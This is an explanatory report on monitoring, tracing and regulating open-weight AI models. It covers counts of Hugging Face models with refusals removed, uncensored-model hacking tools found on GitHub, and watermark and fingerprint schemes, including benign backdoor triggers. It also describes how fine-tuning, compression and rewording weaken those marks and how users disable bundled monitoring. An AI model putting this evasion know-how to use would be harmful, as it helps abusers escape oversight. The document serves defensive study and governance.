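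They divide monitoring into six kinds, according to what an organisation wants to find out:

- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** does the service stay available and consistent?
- **Human factors:** do people understand the system and get good answers from it?
- **Security:** can people attack or misuse it?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
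- **Large-scale impacts:** does it benefit people more widely?

For the hospital, the first might mean checking each month that the model still summarises patient notes correctly, and the fourth might mean searching the logs for attempts to get around its restrictions. But workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, or what to do when something unusual turned up. NIST's announcement of the document lists among the open questions how often to monitor and whether that should depend on the level of risk.

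Staff can also avoid the logs by using AI services on their personal accounts. Participants described this as an obstacle even in organisations that provide an approved tool.

Rao and colleagues limited their work to individual AI systems and the parts they interact with, and left out the spread of models. Their document can therefore help the hospital monitor its own system, but it was not meant to help a developer find out who else is running the model.

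The developer may never learn what the hospital finds. Rao and colleagues cite a developer transparency index, according to which developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and shares the findings. Sharing is difficult even for a willing deployer, because activity logs can contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

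Public databases of AI incidents fill some of the gap, but each defines an incident differently, and workshop participants complained that the records depend heavily on news coverage. A fraud against a large bank is more likely to appear than one that costs a pensioner her savings. Victims also may not know that the fraudster used an AI model, let alone which one.

### Models altered to remove refusals

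Public uploads are easier to count. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages that hold the files of a model or dataset) linked to removing refusals and published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 43 strong search terms and 12 weaker ones, including Chinese and Japanese words, and also collected everything from 15 accounts known to publish many models with refusals removed. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted, rejecting about 30% as irrelevant.

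Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, 3,471 were original models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, 547 were merges, and 178 were datasets for training models not to refuse.

These figures are less exact than they look. No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure how many repositories GPT-5 misclassified or how many the search missed. The search could easily miss a model whose name and description do not mention the change. It also left out ModelScope and other places where people share models, so the true number could well be higher.

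Before November 2025, people published about 89 original models of this kind a month. Then a free tool reduced the work to a single command, and the average rose to about 338 a month. The increase is large enough that a fair amount of error in the counts would not erase it. People used the tool to make 54% of new originals in early 2026, so it probably caused much of the rise.

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications built on these models. Among 44,705 candidates, it found 1,643 that used or recommended one of the models, or had one as the default. It classified 25% of these applications as malicious by design, for purposes such as fraud or making malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous, since a security tester and a criminal might both want them.

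New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The growth started before the new tool came out, and 10a Labs link it to Ollama, a program with its own library of models that people can install with one command. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while 14% had instructions to download a model directly from Hugging Face. Monitoring only Hugging Face would therefore miss a large part of how these models reach users.

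None of this measures how often people use the applications. A programmer may publish one and then abandon it, and a criminal with a profitable tool has a strong reason to keep it off GitHub.

### How 10a Labs found two hacking tools

Two of the applications were by the same GitHub user, who had named one an advanced malware generator and the other a master hacker. Both ran on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, an uncensored version of Mistral's Mixtral model. On GitHub, 201 people had bookmarked the hacking tool and 25 had bookmarked the malware generator.

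10a Labs found them by searching public code. Mistral could not have found them in usage logs because it had none. The search also showed that the user had not needed to retrain anything, because someone else had already removed the refusals. The user supplied instructions, connections to other software and a screen to type into.

10a Labs reported no attacks using either tool. The discovery is good evidence that someone adapted an open model for a harmful purpose and shared the result, but not that the malware worked or harmed anyone.

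Other observers look for evidence of harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse images online, and Casper and colleagues rely partly on it when they discuss the use of modified image models to make synthetic material of this kind. Such an observer can show that misuse of a model has taken place, but only after the offender has shared the images where somebody can find them.

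### How far use restrictions survive

A use restriction could help with monitoring if it stayed attached to every derivative. A hub could then search for models whose makers had broken their terms, and a company would know what it had agreed to. But most leading open models have no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 used permissive software licences. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate policy.

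Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which forbids uses such as making pornography. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, compared each derivative's licence with its parent's and found that such terms can get lost. Some derivatives carried the MIT licence, which allows anyone to sell the model, even though the parent's licence banned commercial use.

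*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models with a recorded parent or derivative. About 13.2% did not keep restrictive terms from an earlier model, for example because someone had relabelled a version of Llama 3 with the permissive Apache licence. This figure understates the problem because the total includes many models that had no restrictions to lose. Half of the models derived from Gemma and from other models with unusual licences lost their licence label in the first step.

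The loss continues with each generation. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026) audited 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face, where uploaders have to restate any restriction each time they make a derivative. The evidence of restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. After *n* steps, the share left is therefore roughly

0.5^(*n* / 1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Beyond seven generations, at least 80% of the descendants lacked sufficient evidence.

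Long chains of derivation matter less than these numbers suggest, because most people download models near the start of a chain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face went to models with two or more rounds of derivation, so losses in the first step affect far more users than losses in later steps.

Licences written specifically for AI models often ban uses such as surveillance. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that these licences survived in only 4.2% of cases where a programmer built a model into an application. The study advises developers who need people to follow their terms to use contracts or gated access as well.

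A missing label does not by itself cancel a model's licence restrictions, so it mainly harms people who would have obeyed them. A company that downloads a relabelled derivative may break the original terms without knowing it, and a hub that searches the labels will find nothing wrong.

### How much abuse could a detector find?

An inference provider could have software check every session for abuse. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 is abusive. The detector catches 99% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million sessions, 100 are abusive, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so the share of alerts that are correct is

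99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Staff would need about 840 hours to review all the alerts at five minutes each. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems.

A second check with the same error rates would leave about 98 real cases and ten false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two detectors that read the same text will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. A provider can also look for accounts with several alerts, which are more informative than one odd request.

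Even an excellent detector finds nothing on machines where nobody has installed it. Suppose observers can see 40% of all use of a model and detect 80% of the abuse there. If abusers choose their machines in the same way as everyone else, the observers find

40% × 80% = 32%

of the abuse. People with something to hide are more likely to run the model privately. If only 10% of abuse takes place where someone can see it, the figure falls to 8%, and a perfect detector would raise it to just 10%.

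These rates are invented, because nobody knows how much abuse happens on private machines. But the calculation shows that once a detector is fairly good, monitoring more of the model's use helps more than improving the detector further.

Developers can partly make up for not seeing how people use the model. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of similar closed models, on the assumption that people attempt much the same things with open ones. They also recommend monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and sharing warnings between companies. Developers can learn from this which kinds of misuse to expect, but not who is responsible.

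*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, gives the best guesses of researchers on the institute's safeguards team about the available techniques. They considered careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights to be among the most important. A developer does both before release, while it can still change its plans.

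The team was more cautious about what can be done once people run the model themselves. It said users can easily disable monitoring software supplied with a model, but the software can still prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated abusers, and other companies can build it into their products. Methods of tracing a model to its source can be defeated with some effort, but the team compared their value to that of fingerprints in a criminal investigation. It thought the main obstacle was getting hubs to adopt them.

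### What can follow a finding

When a hub learns that a model breaks its rules, it can remove the model's page. This makes the model harder to find, and AISI's team expects that halting downloads can slow its spread. But other people may already have copied it. One account in 10a Labs' study had published 192 original models without refusals, and other accounts had made about 1,800 compressed copies of them. Removing all 192 originals from Hugging Face would have left those copies online.

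The people who compress and republish models are easier to target, since three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies. The second largest account had made 936, but its profile and models were no longer on Hugging Face when 10a Labs published its study. 10a Labs reports that copies of these models persist elsewhere. Removing a whole account can also remove models that are not uncensored. The third largest account had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only a small share were uncensored.

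If the problem is a flaw in the model, someone can warn the people who use it, and public information can identify some of them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) searched public projects for 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. It found 3,757 of them in 5,040 GitHub repositories and 657 in Hugging Face Spaces. Each of these projects has a public page where someone could leave the owner a message. Neither count includes companies that use the same models in private software.

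The developer can follow the warning with a corrected version. AISI's team notes that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. This works best when the new version is also more capable, because then even users who don't care about the flaw have a reason to switch, though a criminal who finds the flaw useful will keep the old version.

An inference provider can close an abuser's account and report the person to the police. The closure takes effect immediately, but only on that provider's machines.

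None of these measures changes a copy that someone already has, because the computer running it doesn't need to contact the developer or the hub. The police could seize the computer if they found it.

Defensive measures avoid this problem because they protect the target instead of acting on the model. If investigators discover that criminals are using an open model to exploit a flaw in a mail server, the server's maker can fix the flaw. The fix stops that attack on every server where it is installed, even if the attack comes from a copy of the model nobody knows about. Tse and colleagues also conclude that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem.

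Monitoring is useful even when it finds only a small part of the abuse. A provider that catches one group trying a new attack method can warn everyone at risk from it, whereas closing the group's accounts stops only that group, perhaps for only a day.

### The privacy cost

In the example with 10 million sessions, the provider has to scan about 100,000 harmless sessions for each abusive one. Some of those harmless sessions will contain medical problems, legal disputes or trade secrets. Rao and colleagues mention therapy apps as an example of models handling very private information. Stored logs can also leak, and deleting the names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can reveal who they are.

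A provider can reduce the risk by scanning sessions automatically and quickly deleting those without an alert. In the example, it would still keep about 10,000 harmless sessions for review along with the 99 abusive ones. It could instead keep only summaries of activity across many users. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary might show that requests about hacking doubled in a month, but the provider couldn't tell from it which accounts to close.

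Developers could monitor models that people run themselves by supplying software that reports back. The weights can't send reports on their own, but the program that runs them can connect to the internet. Even a program that only checks for a newer version reveals the user's internet address and roughly when they use the model. These checks let the developer count installations and warn people about a flaw.

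A program that sends users' prompts to the developer would be unacceptable to a hospital that chose open weights to keep patient records private. It would also do little to catch criminals, who can block the connection or use another program, so the developer would mostly collect private requests from people who had done nothing wrong. The optional version check is easier to justify, because users who want to hear about flaws have a reason to leave it on.

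## Can a copy or its output be traced to the original model?

A developer can often show that a model descends from one of its own, even after someone has trained it much further. Tracing a piece of text to a model is less reliable, because the evidence weakens when people fine-tune the model or edit the text. Both kinds of tracing identify a model, not the person who used it.

An investigator may want the answer to any of three questions:

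- **Did this model write the text?** The only evidence may be a fraudulent email.
- **Which base model does this derivative come from?** The derivative's page on a model hub may not name a parent.
- **Which recipient's copy is this?** A developer whose weights leak before release will want to know who had that file.

A test that traces text to a model has to work on whatever the model wrote. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) points out that a test for a copied model can be less demanding, because the developer can rely on a few inputs it chose in advance.

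### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token at random. An output watermark biases this pick.

John Kirchenbauer and five colleagues published the green-list scheme in 2023. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The lists change as the text goes on, so a reader is unlikely to notice the bias. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

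Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A text of *T* tokens that has nothing to do with the key should contain about *T*/2 green ones. If it contains *G*, the test calculates

z = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2)

For 130 green tokens out of 200, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unrelated texts would score that high by chance. The calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss, so it can be wrong if a text repeats phrases.

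A bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 2.7. If the probability of a green token is 50% without the watermark, a bonus of 1 raises it to 73% and a bonus of 2 raises it to 88%. A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but pushes the model towards worse words. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) measured this trade-off on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using 200-token continuations of news articles. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the test detected 96.4% of marked texts at a bonus of 1 and 99.8% at a bonus of 2. The paper also reported perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text and is usually lower for more natural text. It rose from 4.92 without a watermark to 5.51 at a bonus of 1 and 6.65 at a bonus of 2.

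This kind of watermark works for a company that hosts its own model. It offers little protection for open weights, because the software adds the bias and the weights stay the same. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that a user who runs the model can pick tokens directly from the model's own probabilities, which carry no watermark. An inference provider could still leave the watermark on for its customers.

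### Putting the mark in the weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small random number to every entry in one of the model's weight matrices. These numbers are the secret key, ξ. They slightly change how likely the model is to write a given text, whatever software runs it.

To test a text, the developer goes back to the unmarked model and calculates a gradient, *g*. This is the direction in which the weights in that table would have to move to make the text more likely. The test measures how well this direction agrees with the key:

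ψ = ⟨ξ, *g*⟩ / (σ × |*g*|)

The angle brackets again mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, |*g*| is the length of the gradient, and σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. If the marked model wrote the text, *g* tends to point the same way as ξ, so ψ is high. If the text is unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

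That rate holds for any text written independently of the key, including text by people and other models. This matters because a test calibrated only on a model's own unmarked text could wrongly flag people who write differently from the model.

The mark had little effect on quality. Llama 3.1 8B solved 61.1% of a set of school maths problems with the mark and 63.0% without it, and two other models did slightly better with the mark. All these differences could be due to chance.

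MarkTune adds weaker noise at first, then strengthens the signal by training the model to write texts with a higher ψ. The training also penalises the model for getting worse at predicting human text. Training Qwen3-4B-Base took about eight hours on four GPUs. The table compares the methods on that model at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Location of the mark | Texts detected | Perplexity |
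| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mark | None | 1.0% | 4.92 |
| Green list, bonus of 1 | Software | 96.4% | 5.51 |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | Software | 99.8% | 6.65 |
| GaussMark | Weights | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| MarkTune | Weights | 96.4% | 5.04 |

MarkTune also did better on Llama 2 7B, where it detected 98.2% of texts and GaussMark detected 71.2%. Adam Block worked on both methods, so GaussMark, the older one, was probably tested fairly. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that another method of marking the weights had a 92% detection rate at the same false-positive rate and lowered scores on four tests of ability by at most 0.43 percentage points.

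All these figures depend on the length of the text. MarkTune detected 41.4% of texts with 50 tokens, 73.6% with 100 and 99.2% with 400. It would therefore miss most short messages, a serious limitation if the evidence is a text message or social media post.

### How long the marks last

A mark in the weights is useful only if it survives the changes people normally make to open models. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by marking Llama 2 7B in several ways, modifying the model and checking 100 new texts of 200 tokens each. Besides GaussMark, they tested a model that had learned the green-list bias by training on a watermarked model's probabilities. They used a false-positive rate of 5%, which makes detection easier than in the tests above.

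| Change to the model | GaussMark | Learned green list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Light fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 86% | 76% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 48% | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 29% | 22% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 66% | 55% |

Light fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. With only 100 texts, a figure near 50% could be off by about ten points, but the decline is far larger.

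Compression does little damage to the mark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on general text does much more, even when nobody is trying to remove the mark. The figures for fine-tuning on maths look better partly because the test texts were still news articles, and the mark faded considerably more on maths text. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts might therefore weaken the mark most in the contracts the model then writes.

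More training on marked text makes the mark somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues taught the small model GPT-2 the green-list bias using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the test detected the mark in 84% of texts, compared with 73% for the shorter training. They doubt the longer training is practical for large models because of its cost.

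It is unclear whether MarkTune, published later that year, solves the problem. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 96.4% to 73.0% after 1,500 steps of light fine-tuning, to 75.4% after compression to 8 bits, and to 58.4% after merging with another model. Zhao and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning of the watermarked model, which damaged the earlier marks far more than light fine-tuning did.

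Rewording a text also makes it harder to trace. MarkTune detected 85.2% of texts after another program reworded them lightly, but 25.4% after heavier rewording. Someone determined to hide a text's origin can therefore succeed fairly often, so a negative result is weak evidence that a person wrote it.

### Secret questions and answers

A fingerprint lets a developer recognise a model by asking it questions. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), before publishing a model, the developer adds a harmless backdoor by training it to give a fixed answer to a few secret inputs. Each input was a jumble of characters followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and the answer was the Japanese word for hedgehog. Adding ten of these input-answer pairs to a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one GPU.

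Suppose a developer plants ten pairs and finds that a suspect model gives the right answer to at least eight. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of matching each pair, and the pairs were independent, the probability of this result would be

45 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99² + 10 × 0.01⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

or about 4.4 in a million billion. The developer can therefore lose two pairs to fine-tuning and still have overwhelming evidence.

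But the pairs have to be independent, and the ten in the experiment all had the same answer. If 1% of unrelated models answered "hedgehog" to any jumble of characters, the chance of a false match would be 1%, however many pairs the developer used. One fingerprinted model, after fine-tuning, gave the secret answer to 35.7% of inputs that only resembled the real ones. A developer would do better to give each question its own unlikely answer and test the questions on many unrelated models first.

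The fingerprints lasted well in the best versions. With one version, the developer could detect all ten pairs in every derivative of 11 models, but needed some of the derivative's weights to run the test. Another version works through an API, and after fine-tuning on three datasets, 11 of 12 derivatives answered every secret question correctly and the other answered 75%. An earlier design for use through an API kept only 32% to 48% of its pairs on most models, so how well a fingerprint lasts depends heavily on how the developer writes and trains the pairs.

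These datasets had at most 73,000 examples. The results provide little evidence about whether the fingerprint would survive if a company continued training the model for billions of tokens, or if someone deliberately tried to erase it.

### Testing ancestry without a planted mark

Many models carry no mark or fingerprint, because their developers published them before these methods existed or saw no need for them. Researchers can still look for signs that one model came from another.

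Measuring the distance between two models' weights can give the wrong answer about whether one was derived from the other. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, the average distance from Llama 2 7B was 189 for Llemma, a maths model derived from it, but only 145 for Amber, an unrelated model.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a better signal in the order of a model's units. Each layer contains many units, each with its own weights. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the calculation. There is no reason for two models that started from separate random weights to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally keeps their order.

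The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units have the same positions. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. The p-value is the probability that the positions would agree at least as closely as they do here if that hypothesis were true.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. It found all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the models was Llemma, which was derived from Llama 2 by training on another 750 billion tokens. At a 1% threshold, one or two false alarms would be normal among the 141 unrelated pairs, but the p-values of the related pairs were small enough to allow a far stricter threshold.

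This test requires the weights of both models, which must have the same architecture, and disguising a model can defeat it. A second test also works on models with different architectures and despite the disguises the researchers tried. It gave values close to zero for every related pair. For 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, but there is no proof that this always holds. The second test also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build two smaller models.

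A low p-value does not show which model came first, and two derivatives of the same base model also count as related. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimates a family tree from the weights, including the direction of each link. Its method got all but one of the links right for five versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, whose history is public. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

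If a company refuses to hand over its weights, an investigator can compare its model's answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same prompts to the suspect model, the alleged parent and a group of unrelated models. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the alleged parent no more often than with the closest unrelated model. The result depends heavily on which unrelated models are chosen. If, of all the models tested, only the suspect and the alleged parent were trained on a certain collection of medical texts, they might agree unusually often for that reason alone.

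*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests with exact p-values that can be applied to a model or a text, even without the suspect model's weights. The tests require either a large amount of the suspect model's output or retraining several language models. They also need the developer's training data, which most developers keep private, so a developer could run them but outsiders could not easily check the result.

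### Finding which copy leaked

Tests of ancestry cannot tell identical copies apart. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights that Miqu, the model that leaked from a Mistral customer, came from Llama 2 70B, but this would have been true of every customer's copy. To trace a leak to one recipient, a developer has to give each recipient a slightly different version.

GaussMark and MarkTune can produce such versions if the developer uses a separate key for each recipient. Zhao and colleagues tested text from one marked model with ten wrong keys. At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the wrong keys matched 0.8% to 1.4% of the time, as expected by chance.

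The threshold has to become stricter as the number of recipients grows. Suppose a developer has 100 recipients and tests a leaked text against every key. With a 1% chance of error for each of the 99 wrong keys, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient is

1 − 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63%

If the developer lowers the error rate for each key to 0.01%, the overall chance of an error falls to about 1%. At that stricter level, MarkTune detected 80.0% of 200-token texts and GaussMark detected 48.4%.

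A developer that has the leaked file can do much better by subtracting the unmarked weights from the leaked ones and comparing the difference with each key. Two random keys with 10 million numbers each are almost uncorrelated, so the right key should stand out even if someone has compressed the file. Preparing 100 copies is easy with GaussMark, which only adds noise. MarkTune needs eight hours of training per copy, so 100 copies would take more than a month on the same four GPUs.

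### What a match is worth as evidence

In a licence dispute, a test on the weights is probably the strongest technical evidence, because it has an exact error rate and does not depend on a secret that only one side holds. But the developer may have trouble getting the other company's weights. A fingerprint is more practical at first, because the developer can check for it by asking the model ten questions through an ordinary customer account.

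The other company could reply that the developer made up the fingerprint afterwards by searching for odd inputs to which the model already gave a certain answer. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* acknowledges that preventing such false claims of ownership may require a trusted third party. The developer could give that party a hash of the secret pairs before publishing the model, so that it cannot change the pairs later.

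Proof of ancestry does not prove a breach, because most leading open models have permissive licences, and under the others the developer still has to show that the company did something the licence forbids. Ancestry tests also don't cover a new model trained on another model's answers, since Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent. Some marks do carry over through this kind of training. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked Llama 2 7B to imitate a marked one, the test detected 91.6% of its texts, compared with 98.2% for the original. A marked text may therefore come from a model whose weights have no connection to the developer's.

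In a leak inquiry, a match with one recipient's key gives the developer good reason to search that organisation's records for the person responsible.

Misuse cases are harder because the text may be short or edited, and the investigator often doesn't know which model to suspect. The GaussMark and MarkTune tests require the developer's key and unmarked weights, so the investigator would have to ask each developer in turn and trust the answers. A developer could still learn from a positive result that criminals are using its model.

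The risk of a false accusation depends on how many texts people test. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and students wrote 100 of them with a model marked by MarkTune. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would find about 96 of these but also flag 99 of the other 9,900, so about half the accused students would be innocent. At a rate of 0.01%, it would find about 80 and wrongly flag about one. These figures assume that each essay is like the 200-token texts in the experiment.

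Several GaussMark matches for one student are weaker evidence than they seem, because the false-positive rate is an average over all the keys the developer could have drawn, and the developer uses only one. If a student's essays are all in a similar style, an unlucky key could flag many of them. Block and colleagues cite a case in which Massachusetts parents sued a school after it accused their child of cheating with ChatGPT. The case did not involve a watermark, but it shows why a test used against individuals needs a known and very low error rate. Even a correct match shows only that the words came from the model. A student may have used the model to translate their own essay, which the rules might allow.

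Identifying the model that produced a text rarely identifies the user, because anyone who downloads a marked model can write marked text with it. To connect a text with a person, investigators need other evidence, such as an inference provider's logs, a payment or the computer that ran the model. Casper and colleagues add that it is harder to decide who is accountable for a harm when several people have modified a model in turn.

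## Who can be required to protect, check and monitor open models?

Most legal duties for open models fall on their developers, who have the most influence before they publish the weights. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to test them, protect them and report serious incidents. The United States and China rely more on voluntary guidance and export controls. Model hubs and inference providers can still act after release, but they have few legal duties.

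### What each actor could do

| Actor | What it could do | What it has to do now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Guard unreleased weights, test the model without its refusals, sign the files | EU: duties that depend on the model's size and licence. California: a public safety plan for the largest models |
| Model hub | Check signatures, identify uploaders, remove dangerous models | EU: act on reports of illegal content |
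| Inference provider | Check customers, screen requests, state which weights it runs | Follow privacy law and the rules for its own AI products |
| Cloud company | Find out who rents large amounts of computing power | US: check for customers from China and certain other countries |
| Deployer | Keep logs, report flaws to the developer | Follow privacy law. EU: monitor high-risk uses, such as hiring, once that part of the AI Act applies |
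| Government institute | Test models and warn users | Whatever its government assigns; the UK and US institutes cannot block a release |

Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift from developers to hubs and the companies that deploy models. Current law gives hubs little reason to take on this work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to act on reports of illegal content, but it rules out any general duty to monitor what users upload. A model that doesn't refuse requests is usually legal to publish, so a hub can often leave one up after a complaint.

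Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when one person removes a model's refusals and another uses the result to cause harm.

### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. It normally requires a developer to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, it doesn't have to provide the documentation or inform other companies. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

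A model needs more than public weights to qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that ban commercial use or restrict users above a certain size. GLM-5.3's licence has an extra condition for the largest hosting companies, so it might not qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the developer can contest this. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so they would fall under the stricter rules if their developers offered them in the EU.

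According to Tse and colleagues, these rules require developers of open models to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply.

Under the Code, a developer must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. This duty does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights are already public, so each strong open release exempts weaker models from it.

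The duty to report incidents continues after publication. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights. But the developer can report only what it finds out about, and it has no logs of private use. The Code suggests other sources of information, such as user feedback, software repositories and public forums. 10a Labs found two hacking tools by searching public code.

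A company that modifies someone else's model can take on the developer's duties if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Tse and colleagues. As a simpler measure, the Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

Few people who remove a model's refusals would come close to the one-third figure. One pass through the data that O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their filtered models takes about 0.06% of the computing power used in the original training. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still hold the modifier responsible, but it would have to justify this on other grounds.

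Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. An order to withdraw an open model would stop the developer from offering it in the EU, but would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

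### The United States chose to monitor

In 2024 the NTIA compared three policies for "dual-use foundation models", powerful models with at least 10 billion weights that could threaten national security or public safety. The government could restrict publication of their weights, build the capacity to monitor the risks, or accept and even promote openness. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the chapter that compares them, describes serious drawbacks to each.

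Restrictions might slow down rival countries and make biological weapons harder to design. They would also hinder safety research and could drive investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing comparable models, the risks would remain. The NTIA also noted that people make synthetic child sexual abuse images with models well below 10 billion weights, so a rule covering only models above that size would miss one of the clearest harms.

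The NTIA recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about open and closed models, and restrict weights later if the risks justified it. This keeps the benefits of openness while the evidence is uncertain. But a restriction can affect only later releases, so the monitoring has to detect a danger before the first model that poses it is released.

For that, the government would need to test models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 only after the weights came out. An institute can test any open model without the developer's permission once the weights are public, but by then everyone else has access to the model too.

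In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish weights. A year later the government was less welcoming towards Chinese models. Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Federal law still does not appear to require developers to get permission before publishing weights.

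California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the developer secures its unreleased weights, so this duty ends once the weights are released.

### Where export controls could apply

American export rules mostly do not apply to published technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted any model whose weights were public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged at the time that the benefits of publishing open weights outweighed the risks. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

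Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". The period before publication is an obvious candidate. Hoefer (2026) explained in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export rules have long covered software and the electronic transfer of non-public technical data. A developer that sends unpublished weights to a foreign partner could therefore need a licence.

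The US government has already used export law to cut off access to hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, that Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, and that in mid-July only approved American institutions could use Mythos.

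Hoefer pointed out that nobody has settled what the "export" is when a model answers a question from abroad. It could be the weights, the calculation or the capability. The question is easier for a downloadable model, because the developer hands over a file. But an order like the one in June would have worked only before an open model was published, because the developer can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

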